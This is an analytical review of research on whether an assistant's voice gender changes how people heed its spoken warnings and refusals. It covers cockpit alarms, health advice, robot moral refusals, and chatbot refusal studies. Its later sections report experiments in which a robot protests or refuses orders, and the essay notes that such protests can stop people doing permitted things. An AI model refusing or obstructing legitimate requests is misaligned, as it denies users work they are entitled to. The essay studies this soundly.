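In the political calls, as in safety messages, the AI contradicted what people already believed. But participants had signed up for the study, and changing their minds about the defence budget had no consequences for them. Someone cleaning a bathroom has not asked for a warning and wants to finish the job. A refusal differs even more from a political argument, because it blocks what the user is trying to do.

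People sometimes resist a message because they feel it threatens their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Listeners may feel less reactance when a caller gives them arguments and lets them make up their own minds. The political experiment could therefore have missed any difference in how much people resent a restriction from a woman and from a man.

Safety messages also give people less time to think. The calls lasted two or three minutes and contained several arguments, while a spoken warning may last three seconds. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, people who lack the time or motivation to weigh arguments rely more on cues such as who is speaking. A voice's gender could then matter more in a short warning than in a long conversation. This is only a prediction, and Argyle and colleagues found little support for a related one, that an AI is more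 persuasive when interaction encourages people to think harder.

The customer calls that Jia and colleagues studied are more like warnings because the chatbot started the conversation. A stern tone did better than a coquettish one, which is mildly encouraging because a warning may need to sound stern. But a customer who ignores a sales call only misses a purchase, and the chatbot was trying to get customers to do something rather than stop doing something.

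*When Artificial Intelligence Voices Human Concerns* examined how an AI voice affects people's perception of climate risk and their intention to behave in environmentally friendly ways. The experiment used only female AI voices, so it can't show whether a male or a female voice persuades more, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not extend to male voices. They also could not be sure that the online participants kept paying attention.

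A voice that people enjoy may even make them less cautious. University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that humanlike voices make assistants more enjoyable, and that this enjoyment lowers both the security risk people perceive and their intention to stop using the assistant. That research concerned the risks of the assistant itself, but it still gives designers a reason not to assume that people will best heed warnings from the voice they like most.

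Even if heeding worked just like attitude change, the null result would not rule out an effect that matters. If Busby and colleagues had counted how many people heeded a warning, and about half had, they could easily have missed a difference of up to four percentage points between male and female voices with the same number of participants. No single user would notice a four-point difference, but among a million people who heard the warning, it would mean 40,000 more or fewer heeding it.

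## How the voice of a spoken warning affects the response

Persuasion experiments usually assume that the listener has heard and understood the speaker. A spoken warning can fail before that point, for instance because a running tap drowns it out. For a warning to work, the person has to hear it over the noise, understand it, find it urgent enough to interrupt what they are doing, believe it, and act in time. Engineers have studied these steps for decades in aircraft and more recently in cars.

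### Being heard and understood

The masked threshold is the quietest level at which a listener can detect a sound over background noise. Patterson (1982), in *Guidelines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft*, recommended setting the main components of a warning 15 to 25 decibels above this threshold. Crews may miss a quieter warning, while a louder one disrupts thought and conversation. An assistant that speaks at the same volume in a quiet kitchen and beside a running tap could easily fall outside this range.

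Most of the power in speech is below 1,000 hertz, but the band from 1,000 to 3,000 hertz matters most for comprehension, because consonants carry a lot of information with little power. The usual pitch of both men's and women's voices is far below that band, so raising a voice's pitch does not by itself make its consonants easier to hear. Whether a man or a woman is easier to understand probably depends on how the individual voice overlaps in frequency with the background noise. Edworthy, Hellier and Rivers (2003), in *The use of male or female voices in warnings systems*, recommended choosing the speaker on that basis.

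Experiments on cockpit warnings have produced conflicting results. Arrabito's *The Relation Of Vocal Emotions And Gender To Convey Urgency Of Verbal...* presents preliminary findings from 2001. In a sound booth, 26 women and 26 men did a visual tracking task while listening for six warnings, such as "Climb" and "Gear", and pressed the matching button when they heard one. A man and a woman had each recorded every warning in an emotional voice, a monotone and a whisper. Participants chose the right button 97.3% of the time and responded 45 milliseconds faster to the woman's voice.

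A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers about 11 metres in that time, so the difference could matter to a pilot close to the ground, but hardly to someone holding a bottle of toilet cleaner. The speaker's gender may not have caused the difference, because Arrabito used only one speaker of each sex, and the woman may have said the words more quickly.

Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) describes two further experiments that Arrabito published in 2009. Participants again identified warnings during a visual task. In quiet, the speaker's gender made no difference, and people responded fastest to the monotone and urgent voices. When the team added a babble of speech to imitate cockpit radio, both male and female listeners identified the man's warnings fastest and most accurately, unless he whispered them. Arrabito cautioned against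 generalising from one study.

In a much larger study, *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving* (Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2017), 2,669 people from 95 countries rated spoken messages telling a driver to take back control from an automated car. Each person rated 10 of 140 synthetic recordings on five-point scales. When the researchers added noise from inside a Tesla, people found a female voice called Karen easier to understand than a male voice called Will. Without noise, the difference was not statistically significant.

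Loudness could explain this result. The two recordings had almost the same peak volume, but Karen's had an average volume about a third higher (0.051 against 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1). Also, these participants only rated how easy the words were to understand, whereas Arrabito's had to identify them. These experiments don't establish that either men's or women's voices are generally easier to hear, and *Towards a simultaneously speaking bilingual robot* describes the wider research on comprehension in noise as unsettled.

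### Sounding urgent

Wording strongly affects how urgent a warning sounds. Of the 14 phrases that Bazilinskyy and de Winter tested, people rated "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" the most urgent and "Could you please take over?" the least. The researchers also compressed the recordings to about three-quarters of their normal length and stretched them to about one and a half times normal. The faster the speech, the more urgent and commanding it sounded, whichever voice spoke.

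Delivery affected how urgent a voice sounded more than the speaker's gender did. Averaged over all speeds, the most urgent voice was a version of Will, a male voice, that seemed to shout from a distance (3.34 out of 5). The least urgent was the ordinary version of Will (2.95), and both female voices scored between the two. The shouted version was also the quietest recording, so a voice can sound urgent without being loud, but listeners found it the hardest to understand.

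Urgent warnings also get faster reactions. *Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time* reports that people reacted faster to cockpit voice alerts in an urgent tone than in a monotone. Shortening the signals and the gaps between them also helped, though with diminishing returns. In a driving study by Politis and colleagues (2015), cited by Bazilinskyy and de Winter, people reacted 1.3 seconds faster to urgent requests such as "Danger! Collision imminent" than to less urgent ones, such as a weak GPS signal warning. That is almost 30 times the difference Arrabito found between the man's voice and the woman's. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and drivers have little reason to react quickly to a weak GPS signal.

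Most studies find that men and women sound about equally urgent when they say the same words. Hellier and colleagues (2002) found one exception, the word "Note", which sounded more urgent from a man. Bazilinskyy and de Winter found no significant difference for "Note: take over", but they cite two other studies in which a male voice sounded more urgent overall. In an early report in Times Higher Education, undergraduates instead rated words as most urgent in a "female and fearful" voice, though fear may have contributed more to that result than gender. Bazilinskyy and de Winter also cite two papers as evidence that phrases sound more urgent in an urgent tone, one of which is *Acoustic, semantic and phonetic influences in spoken warning signal words* (Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues, 2003).

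Gender seems to add little once researchers account for these differences in sound. Edworthy, Hellier and Rivers found that knowing a speaker's sex did not affect how urgent people judged a warning to be, and that acoustic differences explained why some speakers sounded more urgent. They did see an advantage in women's voices, which can express a wider range of urgency because they usually have a higher pitch and a wider pitch range. But designers can adjust the pitch of any synthetic voice. The US road safety regulator's guidance on spoken warnings in cars nevertheless covers the voice's gender as well as its speed and quality, according to *Multimodal Warnings Design for In-Vehicle Robots under Driving Safety Scenarios*.

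Listeners differ in whether they hear a higher pitch as more urgent. *Changes in Psychoacoustic Recognition and Brain Activity by Types of Fire Alarm* describes an experiment with alarm tones rather than voices. Young men tended to rate high or rising tones as more urgent, but young women did not consistently associate high tones with urgency. Older adults rated every alarm as less urgent than younger adults did. Hearing loss may partly explain their lower ratings, since it usually affects high frequencies first.

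The effect of gender may also depend on the wording. Bazilinskyy and de Winter found that three phrases containing "please" sounded more urgent in the female voice, Karen, while "Take over now" sounded more urgent in the male voice, Will. They suggest that people may hear urgency in a direct order from a man and in a polite request from a woman, and that would fit role congruity theory. But they reported no similar advantage for Will with "Take over immediately", which is just as direct. Since they compared only two voices, the results may only reflect how forcefully the software pronounced "now" and "please" in each voice.

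### Being believed and acted on

A warning that sounds too urgent can distract people from the danger. Patterson described airline warnings so loud that a crew member expecting one might sit with a finger over the cancel button. When a warning sounded unexpectedly, the crew first had to find the button. Crews also had little reason to assume an emergency, because most warnings were false or caused by routine manoeuvres. Bazilinskyy and de Winter found that more urgent phrases were generally less pleasant (a correlation of −0.72), and point out that people may ignore or switch off a system they dislike.

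Too many warnings can make each one less effective. Thorburn (1971), in *Voice Warning Systems*, a review for the US Air Force, gives the example of the F-100 fighter. Engineers installed a beeper that sounded when a pilot flew low and slow with the landing gear still up, and fewer pilots landed without their wheels down. Because the beeper worked, engineers added more beeps for other problems. The original beep then became less effective, and gear-up landings rose again. An assistant that warns about trivial risks as well as serious ones could lose its users' attention in the same way, whatever its voice.

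Even people who believe a warning may not have time to act on it. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite an experiment by Mok and colleagues (2015) in which a lane closed two seconds after an automated car told its driver to take over. Half of the drivers veered off the road. A more urgent voice might have helped them react sooner, but an earlier warning would probably have helped more.

Acting on a warning doesn't always mean acting immediately. In 1969, 12 Air Force pilots flew bombing missions in an F-111 simulator while a hidden camera recorded where they looked. Pilots who heard a tone had to check a panel to find out what had failed, even when the failure was minor. Some who heard a voice recognised that the problem could wait and left it until a less demanding part of the mission. Thorburn saw this as the main advantage of voice warnings. An experiment that counted only immediate responses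 would have scored these pilots as ignoring the warning. The study compared voices with tones, though, so it can't show whether pilots would have responded differently to a warning in a man's voice than to one in a woman's.

### Stories about cockpits and cars

Fighter pilots nicknamed their aircraft's female warning voice "Bitching Betty". According to a popular story, engineers chose a woman's voice so that the warnings would stand out from the men talking on the radio. In *Bitching Betty Speaks*, an article adapted from a history of talking machines, Bell is more cautious, writing that engineers working on the F-15 fighter in the 1970s "purportedly" chose a female voice because they believed it would stand out to male pilots.

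Contemporary documents offer little support for using a female voice. Thorburn recommended a voice warning system for the F-15 for many reasons, including reaction times and the freedom to keep looking out of the cockpit, but did not mention the speaker's sex. All but six of the 97 B-58 bomber pilots who answered a 1967 questionnaire thought their voice warning system contributed to safety, but this does not show that they valued a female voice. In Canada, Arrabito reported in 2001 that the voice in military cockpits was male in all but two types of aircraft, and that military standards did not specify a gender.

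Some aircrew have found female warning voices clearer or more noticeable. In Speech Technology's *The Voice of the F-18 Is Female, Southern, and Not a Professional*, a Navy commander who flew F-18s for more than a decade says the calm female voice got pilots' attention because most of the voices on the radio were male. In 1996, Britain's Defence Research Agency reported on a collision warning system for fast jets that used a male voice on its first flight. The crew asked for a female voice from the second flight onwards because they found it clearer.

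These opinions are plausible, since Patterson warned that crews might briefly miss a spoken warning on a flight deck already full of speech, and a voice unlike the others should be easier to notice. But a woman's voice has that advantage only when most of the other voices are men's, and Arrabito's listeners did better with a man's voice against a background of babble. In AOPA's *The people behind the voices in your cockpit*, an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins says the firm also looks for a voice that "stands out and commands attention", but that this often means a baritone. Some of its international customers ask for a male voice for "cultural" reasons.

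In a similar story about cars, usually traced to Clifford Nass, BMW withdrew a navigation system in Germany because male drivers would not take directions from a woman. Bell notes that Nass advised BMW on voice interfaces but does not mention a withdrawal. The story as usually told includes neither the number of complaints nor a comparison with a male voice, so it doesn't show how often drivers ignored the directions, and drivers who complain about a voice may still follow its directions.

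Bell gives a more specific example from Chrysler, which used a male voice in its 1983 cars. Testers had said that a female voice telling them their oil pressure was low "hit [them] the wrong way". This account is second-hand, from a newspaper editorial published that year, and the number of testers who objected is unknown. It fits the later finding that very feminine assistants lose credibility on masculine tasks, but it does not show that anyone ignored the warning.

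### Health advice from an assistant

Assistants also warn people who have no training and may not know whether the advice is right. *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, Goodman's 2024 dissertation at North Carolina State University, tested whether an assistant's voice affects trust in its medical advice. The participants were 77 adults aged 18 to 29 and 73 aged 65 to 78, with equal numbers of men and women overall. Each heard four assistants, designed to sound like a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman.

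The assistants advised on the symptoms of fictional patients. Goodman adapted 24 cases from research on online symptom checkers, with equal numbers requiring emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. Participants heard six cases from each assistant. After each case, they rated how likely they would be to rely on the advice, and after all six, how much they trusted the assistant. The four assistants gave equivalent guidance, so differences in trust should have come mainly from the voices.

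In Goodman's study, participants trusted the younger man's voice significantly more than the younger woman's or the older man's. But voice had a small effect on trust and reliance, and Goodman found no consistent bias by gender or age. If people trusted men more in general, the older man's voice should also have had an advantage. Goodman used only one voice for each combination of gender and age, so participants may have liked something else about the younger man's voice.

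Goodman had expected people to trust the female voices more. In an earlier experiment on medication advice, Goodman and Mayhorn (2023) found that people put more trust in voices they perceived as female, and Watkins (2021) found that people put the most trust in a young female voice that helped them manage diabetes. Pak and colleagues (2014) found more trust in male agents on a similar diabetes task, although those agents gave their advice as text beside a picture. These mixed results would make it hard to justify choosing a male or a female voice for health warnings on grounds of trust.

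Sharing an assistant's gender and age did not significantly predict trust, but feeling similar to it did. This doesn't prove that feeling similar causes trust, because people may feel more similar to a voice they already trust.

The experiment measured what people said they would do about someone else's symptoms, and a person with chest pain may respond differently. Relying more on the assistant would not always be good either. Goodman cites an audit of 23 symptom checkers that gave accurate advice on where to seek care in only 57% of cases. If a more trusted voice led ten more people to follow such advice, whether or not it was right, about six would follow good advice and four bad advice. The best voice for a health assistant would help people tell good advice from bad, but Goodman's main results cover only how much people trusted and relied on each voice.

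### Humanlike voices and perceived risk

Other research concerns how human a voice sounds, whatever its gender. Andrew Chen's team surveyed 277 users of voice assistants and linked humanlike voices with more enjoyment and less perceived security risk, as the University of Kansas reported in October 2026. Humanlikeness was linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, with no direct link between the two.

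The survey is correlational and did not vary the assistant's gender. The team used structural equation modelling, which tests how well a proposed set of relationships fits the data but can't establish which factor causes which. Enjoyment may make people less worried about security, or people who worry less may find it easier to enjoy an assistant. The survey therefore can't show that users of a friendly or attractive assistant tend to "forget about the security risk", as Chen states.

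The survey also didn't test whether anyone heeded a warning. Its finding concerned the assistant's own risks, so it would be most relevant when an assistant warns about itself, for example by telling a user not to read out a bank card number. If enjoyment does reduce concern, the people who like the voice most may be the least likely to heed the warning. Researchers could test this by giving people dummy card numbers, randomly assigning each person a more or less humanlike voice, and counting how many read the number out after the warning. They could use male and female versions of each voice to find out whether gender makes a further difference.

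## How people judge refusals from male and female assistants

People can take a warning as help, but a refusal denies their request, and a refusal on moral grounds also criticises them for asking. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines tested whether a robot's gender affects how people judge its moral refusals. They found several differences, but about as many as chance would produce. Researchers have better evidence on how to word a refusal, and a little on whether a robot's objection makes people stop.

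### Face threat

Linguists use the concept of face, the public self-image that people want to preserve and enhance, to explain why refusals sting. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 politeness theory, positive face is a person's wish for others to approve of their self-image and desires, and negative face is their wish to act freely, without others imposing on them. A remark threatens face if it goes against either wish. How serious the threat is depends on the difference in power between the two people, how close they are and how much the remark imposes on the hearer.

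Suppose a man asks a robot to check a friend's wallet for money. The robot could refuse without judging the request by saying it can't reach the wallet. Telling him that looking would be wrong expresses disapproval of what he wanted, which is a greater threat to his positive face (his desire for approval).

The reason given for a refusal also determines who gets the blame, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Citing a lack of ability leaves the blame with the speaker, citing a company rule shifts it to an outside authority, and citing a moral reason shifts it to the person who asked. When the researchers gave 16 language models 200 harmful requests each, most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds. Today's chatbots therefore tend to refuse in the way that most blames the user, although the study didn't measure how users react.

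### Matching the refusal to the request

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) proposed that a robot's refusal should threaten the requester's face in proportion to how wrong the request is. They showed 58 Americans videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students the board game Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper refused either by mildly asking whether the student was sure they should be making the request or by sternly calling it wrong.

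Every participant saw all four combinations and rated each reply from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh). The average ratings fitted the proposal.

| | Mild question | Stern rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a hint | About right | Too harsh |
| Request to look in the wallet | Not harsh enough | About right |

Only one of these four results was strong. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For the rebuke to the hint request, the data were almost 89,000 times as probable if people found the rebuke too harsh as if they found it about right. For the mild reply to the wallet request, the ratio was only 2.7, and researchers often treat ratios below 3 as inconclusive.

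Pepper's likeability clearly fell only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a designer who is unsure should choose the milder refusal. They had worried that too gentle a refusal might imply that the robot tacitly approved, but the wording made no meaningful difference to how acceptable people thought it would be for Pepper to comply. This is reassuring about the effect of mild refusals on onlookers, but the experiment can't show whether a student who received one would have left the wallet alone.

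### Bob and Alice

Pepper has a narrow waist and a skirt-like base, so the 2019 results might have applied only to robots that look female. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, repeated the experiment with Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot that they considered less clearly gendered. Half the participants saw Nao as "Bob", with a male synthetic voice and blue subtitles, and the other half saw it as "Alice", with a female voice and pink subtitles. The researchers also varied whether a man or a woman made the requests.

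As before, each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply. The mild reply was "Are you sure that you should be asking me to do that?" and the stern one was "You shouldn't ask me to do that. It's wrong!" The researchers recruited 120 Americans online and analysed the ratings of 118 of them, 64 men and 54 women. They excluded one person who failed an attention check and the only non-binary participant, because one person was too few to draw conclusions from.

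The researchers expected people to judge Alice less favourably than Bob because people may find forceful speech inappropriate from a woman. This reasoning resembles role congruity theory. They also expected men to judge the robot less favourably than women would, and everyone to judge it less favourably when it refused a man.

Participants rated the robot's likeability and said whether each reply was too harsh, direct or polite, or not enough so. As in 2019, people found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request and the mild question not harsh enough for the wallet request, and this time both results were highly significant (p < 0.001). After excluding variance explained by other factors, the seriousness of the request accounted for 40% of the variance in harshness ratings and the wording for 20%.

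The robot's gender had less influence. The researchers reported no overall difference between Alice and Bob in how harsh or polite the refusals seemed, but participants judged a robot of their own gender to be less harsh than one of the other gender (F(1,110) = 7.580, p = 0.007). This effect accounted for about 6% of the variance, and none of the follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups was significant. In the museum experiment by Siegel and colleagues, participants had instead tended to rate a robot of the opposite sex more highly.

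Likeability depended on a combination of all five factors: the gender of the participant, the requester and the robot, the seriousness of the request, and the wording. The researchers therefore analysed male and female participants separately. Men tended to like Bob more and Alice less after stern refusals (F(1,60) = 10.259, p = 0.002). Of all the findings, this one best fits the stereotype that force suits men, but the pairwise comparisons were again not significant.

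An interaction can be statistically significant even when no pairwise difference is. For example, if a stern refusal raised men's liking for Bob by three points and lowered their liking for Alice by three, the six-point difference between those changes might be significant even if neither change was. The study therefore gives some evidence that sternness affected men's opinions of the two robots differently, but it did not establish that men liked a stern Alice less than a mild Alice or a stern Bob.

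Some other pairwise comparisons among men were significant. For example, men liked Bob refusing a man over the wallet more than they liked Alice refusing a woman over the hint (p = 0.001). But these two cases differ in the request and the requester as well as the robot, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the robot's gender.

Women, by contrast, tended to find a robot more likeable when it refused someone of its own gender (Alice refusing a woman, or Bob refusing a man). Again, no pairwise comparison was significant.

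Alice's directness stayed slightly closer than Bob's to what participants considered appropriate. They found Bob too direct even before any refusal, when it was only explaining the game. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people seemed to want the robot to be more forceful when it refused a man. They rated it as too polite to male requesters, and in the wallet scenario they tended to find it less harsh when it refused a man than when it refused a woman. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people more readily see men as deserving blame and women as deserving protection.

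In their review, Perugia and Lisy interpret the interactions as a sign that people view male robots more favourably when they reject commands. The men's likeability ratings fit that interpretation, but the directness ratings do not, and the women's preference depended on who made the request.

### Checking the results against chance

Three of the five factors differed between participants, which divided the 118 people into eight groups of about 15. About 59 people watched each robot, enough to reliably detect an overall difference between Bob and Alice of about half a standard deviation. The more specific findings rest on fewer people. For example, only about 16 men saw Alice refuse a woman.

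The number of possible findings is also a problem. Five factors have five main effects and 26 interactions, and testing these 31 effects on four outcomes takes 124 tests. If nothing had any effect, about six of those tests would still come out significant at the 0.05 level.

It helps to separate the effects that involve someone's gender from those that involve only the request and the wording. The table omits likeability because the researchers did not report its simpler effects after finding the five-way interaction.

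| Harshness, directness and politeness | Tests | Expected by chance | Reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects involving gender | 84 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Effects of request and wording only | 9 | 0.45 | 7 |

The request and the wording clearly mattered, and six of their seven significant results had p-values below 0.001. Gender had four significant results, almost exactly as many as chance would produce. Two of the four had p-values below 0.01, when chance would produce about one, but the excess is small, and one of the two concerned the requester's gender rather than the robot's.

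Gender may still have had an effect, since some of the four findings may be real and the experiment was too small to detect many modest effects. But nobody can tell from these data which of the findings are real, so designers should not rely on any of them.

The finding about men and stern refusals came from the later analysis of men alone, so it is not one of the 124 tests. That analysis had four factors and therefore 15 effects. Correcting for the 15 tests on men's likeability ratings would raise the p-value from 0.002 to 0.03, so the finding would remain significant. It would not remain significant after a correction for all the tests in the study, which makes it a good candidate for a new experiment that tests only this prediction.

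A new experiment should also use several voices for each gender, because Jackson and colleagues used only one. They did not report asking participants which gender they perceived. The names and coloured subtitles probably made the gender obvious, but they may have drawn more attention to it than an ordinary assistant would.

Even a reliable difference in these ratings might not affect whether people heed a refusal. The participants were onlookers, and the robot had threatened someone else's social image. The person in the video showed no reaction to the refusal and could still have picked up the wallet. Someone who finds Alice unpleasantly harsh might still feel too embarrassed to go ahead.

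### A replication on wording

Tom Williams, who worked on both of these experiments, also took part in a larger study of how robots should word a refusal. In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated an experiment first run with 31 students at an engineering university, this time with 200 online participants, almost equally divided between men and women.

Participants watched videos in which two people, Sam and Riley, built circuits with the help of a robot. The robot also kept score and gave out the codes they needed to collect their pay. While Sam was out of the room, Riley made one of four improper requests, which ranged from tampering with a paycode to playing a prank on Sam. The robot replied in one of four styles that Brown and Levinson had described:

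- **Blunt:** direct and unambiguous.
- **Formal:** direct, but with apologies and references to rules.
- **Familiar:** informal and indirect, as if among friends.
- **Hinting:** so indirect that the listener has to infer the criticism.

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales. For harshness, 1 meant extremely polite and 7 extremely harsh.

| Style | Harshness | Appropriateness | Likely effectiveness |
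|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.83 | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Formal | 2.25 | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Familiar | 3.18 | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Hinting | 3.13 | 5.14 | 4.05 |

People thought the two direct styles would work better than the two indirect ones, and they considered the formal style the most appropriate. One participant complained that some replies were neither a yes nor a no. These 2026 results qualify the earlier advice to err on the mild side. The mild reply in the Battleship experiments was an indirect question, but the new results suggest that a robot should instead soften a refusal by apologising or citing a rule, while making clear that it is refusing. People in this study found the formal replies more polite than the hints and the familiar replies, so direct refusals did not have to seem rude.

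Mott and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the idea that harshness should match the seriousness of the request, because the effect of the wording on ratings of proportionality did not depend on the request. But those ratings ran from far too polite for the request to far too harsh, and on such a scale the best wording can depend on the request even when the wording has the same effect on every rating. Suppose a blunt reply always seems one point harsher than a formal one, and any reply seems one point less harsh when the request is serious. The blunt reply could then be right for a serious request and the formal one for a trivial request. The 2019 experiment found the same pattern in its harshness ratings, and Jackson and colleagues took it as support for matching.

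Ratings of effectiveness are a fairer test because they run from bad to good. If the best wording depended on the request, wording and request should interact in these ratings, but Mott and colleagues found moderate evidence against an interaction. Their evidence on appropriateness was inconclusive. Even the blunt replies averaged slightly on the polite side of the harshness scale, so the study could not show what happens when a robot is much too harsh.

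The study also could not show whether the robot's gender matters, because the robot always used the same voice, called "Matthew". One participant wondered whether the robot was a man or a woman and whether that would affect how it answered. Mott and colleagues call for research on this and suggest that the participant's gender may matter too. The advice to be direct is therefore based on one voice with a male name. If the finding about men and stern refusals is real, some men might react worse to the same blunt wording from Alice, and the formal style would be the safer choice for a female voice.

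Participants also judged only how effective a reply was likely to be. They did not see whether Riley gave up.

### Whether a robot's protest stops people

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz measured what people did when a robot objected. In their experiments at Tufts University, participants tested a robot's understanding of speech by ordering it to knock down towers of aluminium cans. The robot had to knock down at least one of three towers, and the researchers told participants that more would be better. Just before the task, a Nao robot finished building the red tower and expressed pride in it.

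When a participant ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, the robot objected that it had just built the tower. After a second order, it pleaded that it had worked hard on it. After a third, it knelt and sobbed. It obeyed only on the fourth order. In the original experiment, about half of the participants who heard the protests left the red tower standing, whereas everyone had the robot knock it down when it did not protest.

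In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested whether people's responses to a robot's protests depended on hearing a voice. The robot protested aloud to 21 people, while another 21 read its protests on a laptop screen. Thirteen of those who heard the protests knocked the red tower down, as did ten of those who read them, but the difference was not significant. The researchers considered it likely that speech made people slightly more hesitant, although more people knocked the tower down after hearing the protests than after reading them. With 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more, so it can't settle whether a voice helps or hinders. A written protest can evidently stop people, since 11 of the 21 who read one left the tower standing.

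The protesting robot's appearance made no clear difference either. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had a second robot protest on behalf of the one that had built the tower. Nine of 13 people knocked the tower down when the second robot was humanoid, and 11 of 14 did when it was a wheeled robot, a modified iRobot Create. These groups were even smaller, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

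The participants' explanations suggest that many stopped out of sympathy. Of the seven people who spared the tower in the second study, six gave a reason. Five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease, and the sixth assumed the robot would never obey. In the study of written protests, ten of the 11 people who spared the tower after reading them mentioned the robot's reluctance. Nobody was in danger and the order was hardly immoral, so these results may not apply to someone who wants to mix cleaners or look in a wallet. A sobbing assistant might also stop people from doing things they have a right to do.

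People who knocked down the red tower agreed much more strongly that the robot was "supposed to" do so than people who spared it (7.7 out of 9, against 3.9). The researchers asked afterwards, so some people may have been justifying their choice. People who spared the tower did not see the robot as significantly more like a person than those who knocked it down. These results suggest that whether people think an assistant is entitled to refuse may matter more than how human it seems. If people expect more obedience from a female assistant, they might override its objections more often.

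Neither study varied the robot's gender, but the tower task would suit such an experiment because it records whether people heed the robot and whether they repeat their orders. If 40% of people stopped for one voice and 55% for another, an experiment would need about 170 people per voice to detect the difference reliably. These experiments had far fewer participants than that, but many online studies of ratings have more.

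### How users react to chatbot refusals

Studies of chatbots have involved many more people, but they used text. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to imagine sending a chatbot a request for a harmless or malicious reason, then rate its reply. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for ways to offend people.

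Participants reacted worst to flat refusals. They preferred a full answer, even when playing someone with malicious motives. The best-rated alternative was partial compliance, in which the chatbot gave general information but left out details someone could act on. This reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Giving an explanation or offering related information helped less.

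The user's motive had a negligible overall effect on these ratings, whereas the seriousness of the request had a large effect in the Battleship experiments. The difference in viewpoint may explain this, since onlookers can consider whether the person deserved a rebuke, while someone who wants an answer mostly cares about getting it. If so, onlookers' ratings are a poor guide to how users will react to a refusal, whatever the assistant's voice. But the participants were only playing a role, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took it.

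Partial compliance also has a safety drawback. The chatbot does not say that it is refusing, so a user may think it has misunderstood and ask again. Users may like the chatbot better for giving a vague answer without realising that they should drop the request.

Explanations may also help less when they are repeated. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, the AI system said it could not answer some questions. When it refused two questions out of 18, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. People disliked these refusals even though they cited missing or conflicting information and did not criticise the user.

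Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied real users rather than volunteers, using logs of conversations with 15 models. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users wrote again after a refusal and after an answer to a similar request. The comparison assumes that similar requests came from similar users, which is plausible but can't be proved from the logs.

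Kireyev obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates, some for the same model in different sets of conversations. In seven, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one, for GPT-3.5, users appeared somewhat more likely to continue after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users retrying the same request.

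This is large-scale observed behaviour, but it doesn't show whether users heeded the refusal. Users who left may have gone to another chatbot, and those who stayed may have accepted a safer alternative or insulted the model. Tang and colleagues' interviewees suggested that chatbots check in with users after refusing them. If users answered honestly, their answers could help researchers tell these outcomes apart.

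None of these chatbot studies varied the assistant's perceived gender. Nahar and colleagues left out logos and usernames to avoid biasing participants. The large differences between types of reply show that wording can matter a great deal without a voice.

A company with a spoken assistant could test the effect of gender directly by assigning users male or female voices at random and comparing what they do after a refusal. Kireyev points out that experiments on refusals are ethically difficult because the company would have to answer some risky requests it would normally refuse. An experiment on voices would avoid that problem because every user would get the same refusal and only the voice would differ.

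## Interruption, exploitation and verbal abuse

People who dislike what an assistant tells them can talk over it, take advantage of it or insult it. If they do this more often when an assistant seems female, a female voice could weaken a refusal or warning even if listeners find it as convincing as a male one. The evidence for this is limited. In one experiment, men interrupted assistants more than women did, but the assistant's voice made no clear difference. In another, people took advantage of partners labelled female more than those labelled male, apparently because they expected the partners labelled female to cooperate. Estimates of verbal abuse range from under 1% to 50%, largely because researchers counted different things.

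### Interrupting a faulty shopping assistant

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) gave people a good reason to interrupt. They recruited 21 women and 19 men around a university campus to test what looked like a prototype smart speaker. An experimenter behind a partition chose its replies. Participants worked through six shopping lists, each with a different assistant. The assistants had neutral names such as Galaxy and Mist, and spoke in a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice.

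Every assistant made one planned mistake, confusing two words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". When the participant objected, the assistant found the right item. It then either apologised and explained the confusion or offered a $10 credit. Coders watched videos of the sessions and recorded whether participants started speaking before the assistant had finished offering the wrong item.

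Men interrupted in 19.8% of trials and women in 9.6%, a significant difference (p = 0.026). The voice had no significant effect (p = 0.435), but the percentages work out to only 33 interruptions in 231 trials, or about 11 per voice, so the study could easily have missed a voice that doubled the rate from 10% to 20%.

Mahmood and Huang suggest that the men's interruptions may reflect a habit of authority, but impatience could also explain them. Participants heard the name of the wrong item before the assistant asked whether to add it to the cart, so they lost nothing by cutting off the question. Interrupting a warning could be more dangerous, because someone who talked over an assistant after the words "chlorine gas" might never hear the instruction to open a window.

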